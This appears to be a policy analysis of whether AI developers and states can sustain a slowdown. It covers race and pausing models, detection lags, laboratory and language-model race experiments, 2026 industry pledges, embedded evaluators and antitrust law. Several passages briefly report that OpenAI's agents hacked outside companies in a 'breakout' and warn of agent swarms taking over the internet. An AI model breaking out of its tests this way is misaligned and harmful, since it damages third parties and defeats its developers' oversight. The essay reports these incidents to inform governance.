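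A moratorium also looks harder when the states are unequal. Suppose one state has a moderate lead, which gives it an 88% chance of winning if both pause and a 62% chance if only the laggard races. The moratorium paper's formulas then imply that the leader should pause, even against a racing laggard, once the harm from a disaster is about 1.4 times the value of the prize. The laggard should keep racing until the harm reaches about 3.6 times that value. Between these figures, the leader pauses while the laggard races, which is what American opponents of a pause fear from China.

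### Where the models are weak

Real rivals choose more than once. In an experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but it increased the risk of a setback for a player who won or tied. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often people chose unsafe development. They were more likely to choose it after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it more often when they were behind.

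These findings about rivals and position came from exploratory analysis, done after the planned tests showed no effect. The setback hit only the player who took the risk, so the experiment did not test how people respond to a shared disaster. The experiment still gives some reason to doubt that actors respond to danger as smoothly as the formulas imply.

Abraham and colleagues partly address the problem of time with a model in which AGI arrives in an unknown round and each country keeps to one strategy until then. Careful development can be worthwhile in this model if it earns more in the meantime, perhaps because customers prefer reliable products. Suppose accelerating against a careful rival would give a country a net gain of 20 when AGI arrives. If the chance of AGI in each round is 10%, careful development needs to earn only about 2.2 more per round to make restraint worthwhile. If the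 chance is 50%, it needs to earn 20 more per round. Expecting AGI soon therefore makes restraint harder, even if the danger is the same.

The models also assume that both sides know the probabilities and agree on them. Roussel and colleagues base their 15% partly on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. In the numerical example with D at 400, 10% is the threshold at which restraint becomes the better choice, so experts who agreed on everything else could still disagree about which game the rivals were playing. The surveys also asked about the danger from AI in general, whereas a government deciding whether to race needs to know how much danger its own racing would add, which is probably less.

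A state also contains people with different interests. A president who expected to leave office before most of the harm occurred might count only a quarter of a loss of 400, and so act as if D were 100. The risk needed to deter racing would then rise from 10% to 25%, and a 15% risk would no longer be enough. For a company that cares only about money and cannot lose more than it owns, a disaster may be no worse than losing the race. D is then close to 0 and the company is in a prisoner's dilemma, even if its government is in an assurance game. Founders and staff who fear for their own lives may put D higher.

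The assumption that the winner takes everything may matter most. If the winner of a race gets 70 and the loser 30, with the other figures unchanged, restraint is in a rival's interest at much lower levels of danger. It becomes the best reply to restraint once D exceeds about 63, instead of 233, and the best reply to racing once D exceeds 290, instead of 800.

Coming second can have advantages. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci find that the benefits of being first can make firms deploy AI too early, but that firms may also delay to learn from a rival's experiments. Leads in AI have so far been short, which has left room for more than one successful company. Governments that expect self-improving AI to make leads last will treat the race as winner-takes-all, and will need much more fear of disaster or much more trust in their rivals before they hold back.

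## Can rivals sustain restraint over a long race?

Developers and governments face the same rivals year after year, so a side that races now has to consider how the others will respond later. The one-time models mostly leave that response out. When rivals choose repeatedly, fear of retaliation can make restraint worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma, if they detect breaches soon enough.

### Retaliation and the detection lag

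Suppose two rivals play a prisoner's dilemma every round. Each gets R when both hold back and P when both race, and a rival that races alone gets T. These letters represent the sizes of the payoffs, not just their order. The discount factor d is the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. It is below 1 because the rivals are impatient and the contest may end before then.

Each side holds back until it discovers that the other has raced, and then races for ever. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. The threat is credible because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. The detection lag, k, is the number of rounds a side can race before its rival finds out and responds. A defector gets T for k rounds and P in every later round, while a side that keeps its word gets R throughout. The first k rounds carry a share 1 − d^k of the total weight and the later ones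 carry d^k, so restraint pays at least as well when

R ≥ (1 − d^k)T + d^k P

which rearranges to

d^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

If T is 5, R is 3, P is 1 and d is 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.5. Since d^6 is 0.53 and d^7 is 0.48, restraint is sustainable with a lag of up to six rounds. In present value, holding back forever is worth 30, while defecting is worth 28.7 with a six-round lag and 30.9 with a seven-round lag.

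| Discount factor d | Payoff from racing alone, T | Longest lag that restraint survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 6 rounds |
| 0.95 | 5 | 13 rounds |
| 0.8 | 5 | 3 rounds |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2 rounds |
| 0.9 | 25 | none |

Restraint is easier to sustain when rivals are patient, because the punishment for racing comes later, and harder when racing is more tempting. If rivals see a 30% chance each round that advanced AI will end the contest, the discount factor d can be no higher than 0.7, and restraint survives a lag of only one round. It helps that nobody knows when the contest will end. If both sides knew which round was the last, neither would fear retaliation after it, so both would race. They would then have nothing to lose by racing in the round before, and so on back to the start.

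Even when the condition holds, restraint is only one possible outcome. If two rivals each expect the other to race forever, both will race. Under the grim trigger, a single false alarm also starts a permanent race. Rivals could instead agree to race for a few rounds after a breach and then return to restraint, which makes mistakes less harmful but also weakens the threat.

### A lead that ends the game

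The formula assumes that the rival can still hurt the defector after finding out. Suppose instead that four rounds of secret racing win the contest for good, and that the winner keeps collecting 5 in every later round. If the detection lag is four rounds or more, defection is worth 50 and restraint 30 when d is 0.9. Raising d to 0.95 makes the figures 100 and 60. More patience no longer favours restraint, because the later rounds now bring the defector a prize instead of punishment.

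*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower that pay for monitoring. If monitoring reveals in time that one country has secretly advanced, both go back to racing. If it doesn't, the cheater wins. In the model, the cheater can't be punished later, so deterrence has to work before the lead becomes decisive.

In Gan's example, the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country before the cost of monitoring, a successful secret advance is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1. A country gains nothing on average by cheating if it has a 32% chance of getting caught in time, because 32% of 1 plus 68% of 3.2 is about 2.5. Fairly unreliable monitoring can therefore deter a country that calculates this way, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

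A pause becomes harder to sustain the longer it lasts. Both countries keep adding compute, so a cheater could catch up faster. In Gan's model, the follower starts six months behind. It would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, because it relies mostly on the leader's ideas and has less to copy as the gap closes. After a two-year pause, closing the same gap would take 5.7 months. The countries would then have to detect a breach sooner, which costs more. At the start, enough monitoring to deter the follower costs each country about 0.86, well below the 1.5 that each gains by avoiding a race. By month 24, it would cost about 1.80. The two countries can sustain the pause only until month 18.9.

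That date depends on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and a debatable idea of what counts as decisive. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader resumes after 36 months and still reaches the most advanced level first. Cheating wins only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example in a war. The date is harder to believe than the general result that breaking a pause becomes quicker every month if the pause allows compute to keep growing.

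### Racing and pacing

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that can change speed at any moment and never gain a decisive lead. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and public preparedness, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can happen at any time, and is more likely the further the firm is above the threshold.

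A firm's own capability raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's capability lowers them at a smaller rate β. If both race, profits therefore grow at α − β. The firms discount future profits at a rate r.

Under the racing strategy, a firm always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, two firms that are level at the safety threshold both advance at speed g, the same speed as safety. If one firm falls behind, it races to catch up, and the leader decides whether to wait for it. If the firms are level but slightly above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up.

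An income that starts at 1, grows at a rate x and is discounted at a rate r is worth 1/(r − x) in total. Joint pacing makes profits grow at g(α − β) without risk, so it is worth

1 / (r − g(α − β))

Joint racing makes them grow at α − β, but a disaster may end them. The danger rises as the firms pull away from the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh summarise it in an "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would reduce the value of racing by the same amount. A constant hazard, h, works like extra discounting, so joint racing is worth

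1 / (r − (α − β) + h)

Joint pacing pays at least as well when its denominator is no larger, which means

h ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the profit growth that the firms give up by slowing down together. It equals 0.5 when α is 2, β is 1, r is 3 and g is 0.5. With these values and h at 0.9, pacing is worth 0.40 and racing is worth 0.345, so both firms are better off pacing.

This inequality compares joint pacing with joint racing, but it does not show that either is an equilibrium. When each firm sees the other's progress immediately, pacing is an equilibrium at or above the same cutoff. A firm that stops pacing can always get at least the value of joint racing, since its rival cannot go faster than full speed, so pacing must be worth at least that much. If it is, the threat of a permanent race is enough to keep both firms pacing.

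Racing can be an equilibrium even when pacing is one too. When both firms slow down, each loses growth of (1 − g)α but avoids damage of (1 − g)β from its rival's progress. A firm that slows down alone loses the growth and still suffers the damage. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium until h exceeds (1 − g)α, which is 1 in the example. The firms cannot sustain pacing when h is below 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and above 1 only pacing is. In one of the paper's examples, with h at 0.9, a firm with a small lead lets its rival catch up and then resumes racing. It earns 0.340, compared with 0.345 if it had raced throughout.

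Some executives talk as if they were in the middle range. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. When asked in January whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, he replied, "I think so." Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier because the firms give up less growth. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the lower cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the upper one from 1 to 0.5. A constant hazard of 0.9 is then enough to rule out racing as an equilibrium. This result is more hopeful for safety research than that of Stafford and colleagues. In their model, a modest improvement in safety could lead states to use a version they had avoided.

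The starting point also matters. Rivals that put off pacing can lose the option, because capabilities already above the threshold stay dangerous during a pause, which makes waiting risky. The model's unit of time has no fixed length. If it is ten years, then with the figures above and a constant hazard of 0.9, level firms would wait up to about 15 months for safety to catch up, and would race if it needed longer.

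Cooperation in this model is also not always as safe as it could be. If the firms are patient enough, both can earn more by taking turns moving ahead of the threshold than by keeping pace with it. Outsiders would bear part of the extra risk without sharing the profits.

### What hidden progress changes

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that races while its progress is hidden gains a permanent lead over its rival and earns higher profits until a disaster occurs.

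The table applies the paper's formulas to the same example, with a constant hazard and ten years as the unit of time. Joint pacing is worth 0.400 in every row. The discount rate is about 26% a year. None of the figures is an estimate for real firms.

| Hazard h | Chance of disaster in ten years of racing | Value of joint racing | Equilibrium if progress is public | Longest hidden period that pacing survives |
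|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 33% | 0.417 | Racing | none |
| 0.6 | 45% | 0.385 | Racing or pacing | about 10 months |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.345 | Racing or pacing | about 6 years |
| 1.2 | 70% | 0.313 | Pacing | any length |

When h is 0.6, both firms prefer joint pacing to joint racing, but they cannot sustain pacing if progress stays hidden for a year. Hidden progress affects whether each firm can resist cheating, not which joint outcome they prefer. It also makes joint racing a possible equilibrium at every level of danger, including the level in the last row. Six years looks long compared with Gan's figures because a lead in this model raises profits but never wins the contest.

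The model assumes that both firms know where the safety threshold is and agree on how dangerous it is to cross it. Real developers disagree about both, and a firm that sincerely thinks its AI system is safe may look to its rival as if it is cheating. The model also assumes that safety advances at the same speed whatever the firms do, but in practice developers do much of the safety research themselves and could neglect it.

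A modest improvement in monitoring can undo restraint that depends on trust, while a large one restores it. *Racing to Ruin* models two firms that can each stop only once, for good, and that learn of a rival's stop after a random delay. Each suspects that the other may be a fanatic who will never stop. With too little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. In the paper's example, the danger is so high that even slight trust is valuable, and each firm sees an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, two rational firms can both stop at the outset. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, each prefers to keep racing until it sees the other stop, so neither stops. A firm does better by stopping first only when the average delay is below about 0.6.

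### People in a laboratory race

These models assume that players calculate well, but the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han gave some reason to doubt that. The researchers recruited 471 participants through the online platform Prolific, and 340 finished. About 44% of the sample was from South Africa and 11% from Poland. Participants received £2 plus a bonus of up to £5.

Each participant ran a company that competed with a stranger's. In every round, choosing Safe moved the company forward one step and choosing Unsafe moved it one and a half. Each player earned 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. After the first five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, or half that in a tie.

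A winner could lose everything in a setback. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each, while two who always chose Unsafe would expect only 6.8 each if the maximum risk was 90%. But even in that group, a player could exploit a rival who always chose Safe, because a single Unsafe choice was enough to win the race and would earn about 99 points on average.

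The researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed. Participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both the 60% and the 90% group, and their appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice between six gambles, did not predict their behaviour in the race. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results. Its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time, about a third of a standard deviation more than the others, so the level of risk did make some difference.

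The opponent's last move mattered more. In a regression that also included the player's own last move and position in the race, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent had chosen Unsafe. This resembles tit for tat, the strategy of copying the other side's last move, which is common in experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The pattern is less certain than this result suggests, because the effect was less than half as large and just missed statistical significance in the type of regression the researchers had planned in advance, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout.

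The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe choices is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each additional step of lead went with about 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe. That estimate was barely statistically significant, and it lost significance when the researchers left the player's first move out of the regression. After a player had chosen Unsafe, a larger lead went with higher odds of choosing Unsafe again. The simpler regressions showed no clear relationship between position and choice, though players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. Because choosing Unsafe also puts players ahead, the experiment cannot cleanly separate the effect of position from players' existing habits of choosing Safe or Unsafe.

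### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues put seven language models through the same two-player race and compared them with 340 of the human players. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 were at 22% and 33%.

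Each model played much more uniformly than people did. A clustering program sorted the five-round histories into eleven common patterns, and the human players displayed all of them. Three patterns covered 95% of GPT-5-nano's games, and two covered all of Claude Opus 5's. GPT-5.4-nano also behaved differently from people, even though its average of 54% was close to theirs. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of people's choices but helped little in predicting the model's.

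The researchers also tested whether a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not one of the seven, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. The seven models may do better, but a sensible-looking sequence of moves does not prove that they do.

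Instructions changed how the models played far more than the risk of a setback changed how people played. Pham and colleagues told some models that the executive they were playing was cautious, and others that the executive loved risk. Replacing the most cautious description with the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

### Boards and cabinets

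A cabinet deciding whether to pause AI development differs from a Prolific participant in nearly every respect that matters in the theory. The participants could not talk to each other, sign agreements or punish a cheat after the race. Their races lasted nine or ten rounds on average, with a £2 prize for the winner. Most importantly, nobody had to fear a disaster caused by a rival. Two Unsafe choices also paid more in each round than two Safe ones, so players had an immediate reason to prefer that both race.

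Boards and cabinets deliberate before they act and have analysts who can tell a 60% risk from a 90% one, so they might respond to danger more as the formulas predict. But they also answer to shareholders, voters or generals who may punish them for falling behind, and neither study tested that pressure.

The tendency to respond in kind is the finding most likely to carry over, because it also appears in many other experiments and the theory of repeated games relies on retaliation. It makes an agreement easier to keep when rivals match each other's caution, but it can turn a misunderstanding into a race if they match every apparent breach.

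The language models are even weaker stand-ins. If a ministry used one to predict how a foreign cabinet would respond to a pause, the prediction might mostly reflect how the ministry's own staff had described that cabinet in the prompt.

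## Can competing developers agree to slow down by themselves?

In theory, rivals can keep holding back if they are patient and can see what the others are doing. To slow down without waiting for a government, developers must reach an agreement that each of them thinks is worth keeping. Askell and colleagues name five conditions that make companies more likely to hold back: they trust each other (high trust), gain a lot if everyone holds back (shared upside), lose little by holding back alone (low exposure), gain little by racing alone (low advantage), and suffer badly if everyone races (shared downside).

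The five conditions correspond to the terms of a simple sum. Let q be the chance, in a developer's estimate, that its rival will hold back. As before, the developer gets R if both hold back, T if it races alone and P if both race. Let S be what it gets if it holds back alone. Holding back pays when

qR + (1 − q)S ≥ qT + (1 − q)P

If R is 50, T is 40, P is 10 and S is 0, the developer needs to think its rival is at least 50% likely to hold back. The table changes one payoff at a time.

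| Change | Trust needed (q) |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| More shared upside: R rises to 60 | 33% |
| Less exposure: S rises to 5 | 33% |
| Less advantage from racing alone: T falls to 30 | 33% |
| Worse shared downside: P falls to 5 | 33% |
| More advantage from racing alone: T rises to 55 | No amount is enough |

In the last row the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, where trust can't help until the other payoffs change.

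### The conditions in late 2026

The shared downside has become much easier to see since OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had hacked other companies. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. One company's dangerous model can also delay another's product. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the US government made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after finding that the model had abilities like those that had led the government to restrict Anthropic's models.

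A joint slowdown would also be more useful now than in 2023. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. He argues that an extra year or two of alignment work now, before models reach critical abilities, could greatly reduce the danger. His company would do much of that work, but his basic point is sound, because the value of a delay depends on how people use it.

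Exposure and advantage are much less favourable to an agreement. Developers have bills to pay whether or not they release new models, and a company that kept going while the others slowed down might use its own AI to extend its lead. The market leader is less exposed than the rest because it can lose some of its lead and still be ahead.

Trust is probably the weakest of the five. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a September New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A rival deciding whether to slow down alongside OpenAI would have to take that into account, and would know even less about what OpenAI was currently doing.

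### What the developers said in 2026

On 4 June Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios. At the same time, it disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code and warned that AI might soon be able to build its successors without meaningful human oversight.

The employees' petition, "Pacing the Frontier", followed on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the breakout. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao), and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down, nor did they propose a speed or say when a slowdown should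 start. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted to be able to pause later, rather than an actual pause now.

The statement's modest demands help to explain why so many people signed it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped to shape the wording. The Decoder observed that the signatories disagreed among themselves. People can ask for a way to slow down whether they expect to need it next month or never, so the statement is good evidence that the signatories are worried, but not that the companies would accept any particular limit.

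Amodei's essay of 12 September was more specific. It set out three steps:

1. Each leading developer gives a team of outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law is an obstacle.
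3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to taking the first step on its own. Each step is harder than the one before, and the first is the easiest for a company to take alone because an evaluator's presence doesn't delay a model. Amodei used "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to make each model safe and that outsiders should confirm they had done so. He did not mean a halt to training.

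Altman answered within a day. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," he wrote, and he promised that OpenAI would give evaluators the same kind of access. Of these replies, only his contained a promise that anyone could later check. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted, "Dario is right." Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, quotes both men. The blogger Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, says that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed too, which fits his January comments about a pause that everyone joined.

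On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, but the signatories agreed to nothing about the speed of development. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", and his adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Amodei called it only "a start". Basu describes it as a formal version of industry self-regulation.

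### What they have done since

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, had begun work with employee-like access. OpenAI followed on 16 November, announcing four groups of assessors, on quite different terms, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff, with SecureBio and Accenture also working as evaluators | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
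| Access | Company equipment, workspace and internal tools | Selected models, data, staff and systems that each agreed assessment needs |
| Length | Described as ongoing in Amodei's pledge | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Publication | METR publishes its results, but Anthropic can redact confidential material | Apollo publishes two reports, but OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential material |

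*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes OpenAI's choice of partners but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. Many safety researchers said much the same in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The shortfall matters because an evaluator with free access inside the company can follow up something odd, while one given a fixed list of materials can miss whatever the company left off it. Apollo's staff also can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. They did secure the right to explain publicly how such limits affect their conclusions, which *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) treats as essential.

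Employee-like access has limits too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

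A company has an understandable reason to keep secret how fast its research is accelerating, because the evidence might help a rival speed up. But the rival would want to know this before agreeing to slow down, which is a problem for any pacing agreement. An evaluator can get round it by seeing everything and telling the rival only whether the company has kept to the agreement, though the rival must then trust the evaluator.

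The Accord appears to be the firmest public commitment that Google, Meta and xAI have made. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported in December that the signatories had set a 31 December deadline for hiring auditors and dates in January for control standards and board reviews. A company could meet those dates with an auditor who sees far less than METR sees at Anthropic.

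In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf, a critic of the industry's leaders, doubts that even the stronger version will work. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf notes that banks admit supervisors because governments make them. He expects evaluators to be badly outmatched or to take better-paid jobs at the companies they evaluate, and he compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraud it failed to stop. Anthropic's answer is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company, which removes one conflict of interest but doesn't stop a developer from ending the arrangement over a damaging finding. METR's disclosure of how much Anthropic had redacted is a better sign of independence, since an evaluator under Anthropic's influence would have had strong reason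 to keep quiet.

### Three designs for cooperation

Proposals for closer cooperation among developers have existed for years. They differ in who has to act first and in how much one refusal would undermine the plan.

**Sharing information.** Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The developer that discovers a problem makes the first move by telling the others. If one company refuses to share, the rest miss out on what it knows, and it may still benefit from what they publish, but they are no worse off for warning each other. Sharing carries little risk, which is why this form of cooperation already exists. It also doesn't slow a company down unless that company decides to fix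 a problem it has learned about.

**Coordinated pausing.** *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that when one developer's model proves dangerous in testing, all developers should pause work on similar models. Developers would test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to design biological weapons. A developer whose model failed would stop training and deploying it and similar models, and would stop publishing related research. The other developers would learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models. The developer whose model failed would then investigate and add safeguards. Work would resume only when the models passed a safety threshold, which Alaga and Schuett suggest setting higher than the one that triggered the pause.

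Under this design, a developer loses less by testing honestly. Suppose a company has a three-month lead and finds a danger that takes three months to fix. Pausing alone would use up its lead. If its rivals pause too, it keeps the lead, so it has less reason to avoid looking for dangers. But the design may also tempt a company that is behind to trigger a pause so that it can catch up. Alaga and Schuett raise this risk for a version in which different auditors use different tests.

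Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a coordinated pause. In the weakest, developers pause voluntarily and only public pressure holds them to it. In the second, they sign a contract with penalties, though a company could choose to pay the penalty and carry on. In the third, they all hire the same auditor, which tests every company's models and tells the others when one fails. In the strictest, the law requires the pause and a regulator decides when it ends. Alaga and Schuett find the single auditor especially promising because it applies the same tests to everyone and doesn't need new legislation. However, under any of the voluntary versions, one developer that stays out may be enough to cause severe harm, and the pause would give that developer time to overtake the participants.

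The July breakout shows how far the industry was from such a scheme. OpenAI paused its own training, according to Axios, and shut down the unreleased model involved. But Hugging Face, one of the victims, had contained the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests, so a scheme that relied on OpenAI to notify its rivals would have started late. METR has since begun working inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, somewhat like a shared auditor, but its job at both is to assess and report, not to order a pause.

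**Assisting the leader.** OpenAI took a different approach in its 2018 Charter, promising to help a rival that was close to AGI, but only if the rival was safety-conscious and shared OpenAI's values. The Charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. Under this approach, the company that is behind moves first and makes the largest possible concession.

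If every follower honoured such a clause, the leader would have no reason to rush, but if only OpenAI did, the leader would gain OpenAI's help and still have to race everyone else. The clause also leaves OpenAI to judge whether a rival is safe enough and close enough to deserve help, and a company that would rather keep competing can decide that the rival doesn't qualify. In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were still competing, even though both were warning that AI was beginning to improve itself.

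| Design | Who moves first | If one developer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information | The developer that finds a problem | The others know less but can go on sharing |
| Coordinated pausing | The developer whose model fails a test | It can overtake those that pause |
| Assisting the leader | The developer that is behind | The leader still has a rival to outrun |

### Why a joint slowdown can look like a cartel

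A company may slow down on its own for any reason, but competitors that agree to slow down together may break antitrust law, which rests on the idea that buyers do better when sellers compete. Suppose two developers have 10 million subscribers between them, and each plans to release a better model in January to win over the other's customers. If they agree to wait until July, and the improvement is worth $5 a month to each subscriber, the delay costs subscribers $300 million. Meanwhile, the companies charge the same price and save the expense of competing. Oil producers harm their customers in much the same way when they agree to pump less.

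In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn the plainest cases, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, whatever the justification. They judge other agreements by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to competition, and safety does not fit easily into either category. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court held that a belief that competition is harmful is no defence and that such arguments should be made to Congress.

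Judges have some reason to be suspicious of agreements about the pace of technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and the companies settled without admitting it. A slowdown in AI capabilities is meant to protect the public, whereas that delay harmed it, but both involve rivals agreeing not to outdo each other in research.

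The law therefore treats the three designs differently. Developers can usually share a warning about a vulnerability with little legal risk, provided they don't discuss prices or release dates. A contract to pause is much riskier. Alaga and Schuett suggest that developers could avoid this risk by each signing a separate agreement with the Frontier Model Forum or an auditor, though they add that they are not antitrust experts. Separate agreements would still carry some risk, because American courts have sometimes found a conspiracy among competitors who dealt only with a common middleman, if each joined on the understanding that the others would.

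Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let competitors talk about safety. By Constantin's account, he wanted governments only to permit the talks, not to take part in them. Altman said safety work does not need to wait for a waiver.

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The claim looks weak on the public record, because endorsing a rival's view is not the same as agreeing to restrict output, the only firm promise was about evaluators, and American law generally protects companies that petition the government together. Private messages between the companies could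 strengthen it. Antitrust suits often take years, and this one was less than three months old in early December. Even a weak suit may lead lawyers to advise executives to stop talking to each other, since plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses.

An American waiver would not protect the companies in Europe. Until 2004, companies could ask the European Commission to exempt an agreement in advance. Now they must judge for themselves whether an agreement's benefits to consumers and technical progress justify its restrictions, and the Commission can fine them up to 10% of their worldwide turnover if they judge wrongly. The Commission can give informal guidance on new questions, but this guidance does not bind the courts. Constantin notes that the Commission's only soft safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability, and that as of September nobody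 had asked it for anything similar on AI.

### The case against an exemption

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. Existing law already allows much of what developers say they want, including sharing security warnings, giving evaluators access and publishing test results. Karpf adds that the Federal Trade Commission could do far more with its existing powers to hold companies liable for harm.

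This is a good answer to the claim that antitrust law prevents safety work. It is weaker on pacing, because a shared limit on the rate of progress is the part of Amodei's plan that most resembles an agreement to restrict output. Guidance from regulators might settle which conversations are legally safe, but it would not necessarily stop a private lawsuit.

Critics also repeat the charge that limits would favour the leaders. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere but says that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, and Trent compares talk of the frontier to a moat. How far they are right depends on the kind of limit. Suppose the leader scores 100 on some scale of capability and a challenger scores 80. If every company may advance by at most 10 points a year, the challenger stays 20 points behind while the limit lasts. If instead no company may go above 100 until safety research catches up, the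 leader must stop at once while the challenger closes the gap. A leader that proposed the second kind of limit would be much harder to accuse of protecting its position. But a leader would also find this kind harder to accept, and its investors would have good reason to object.

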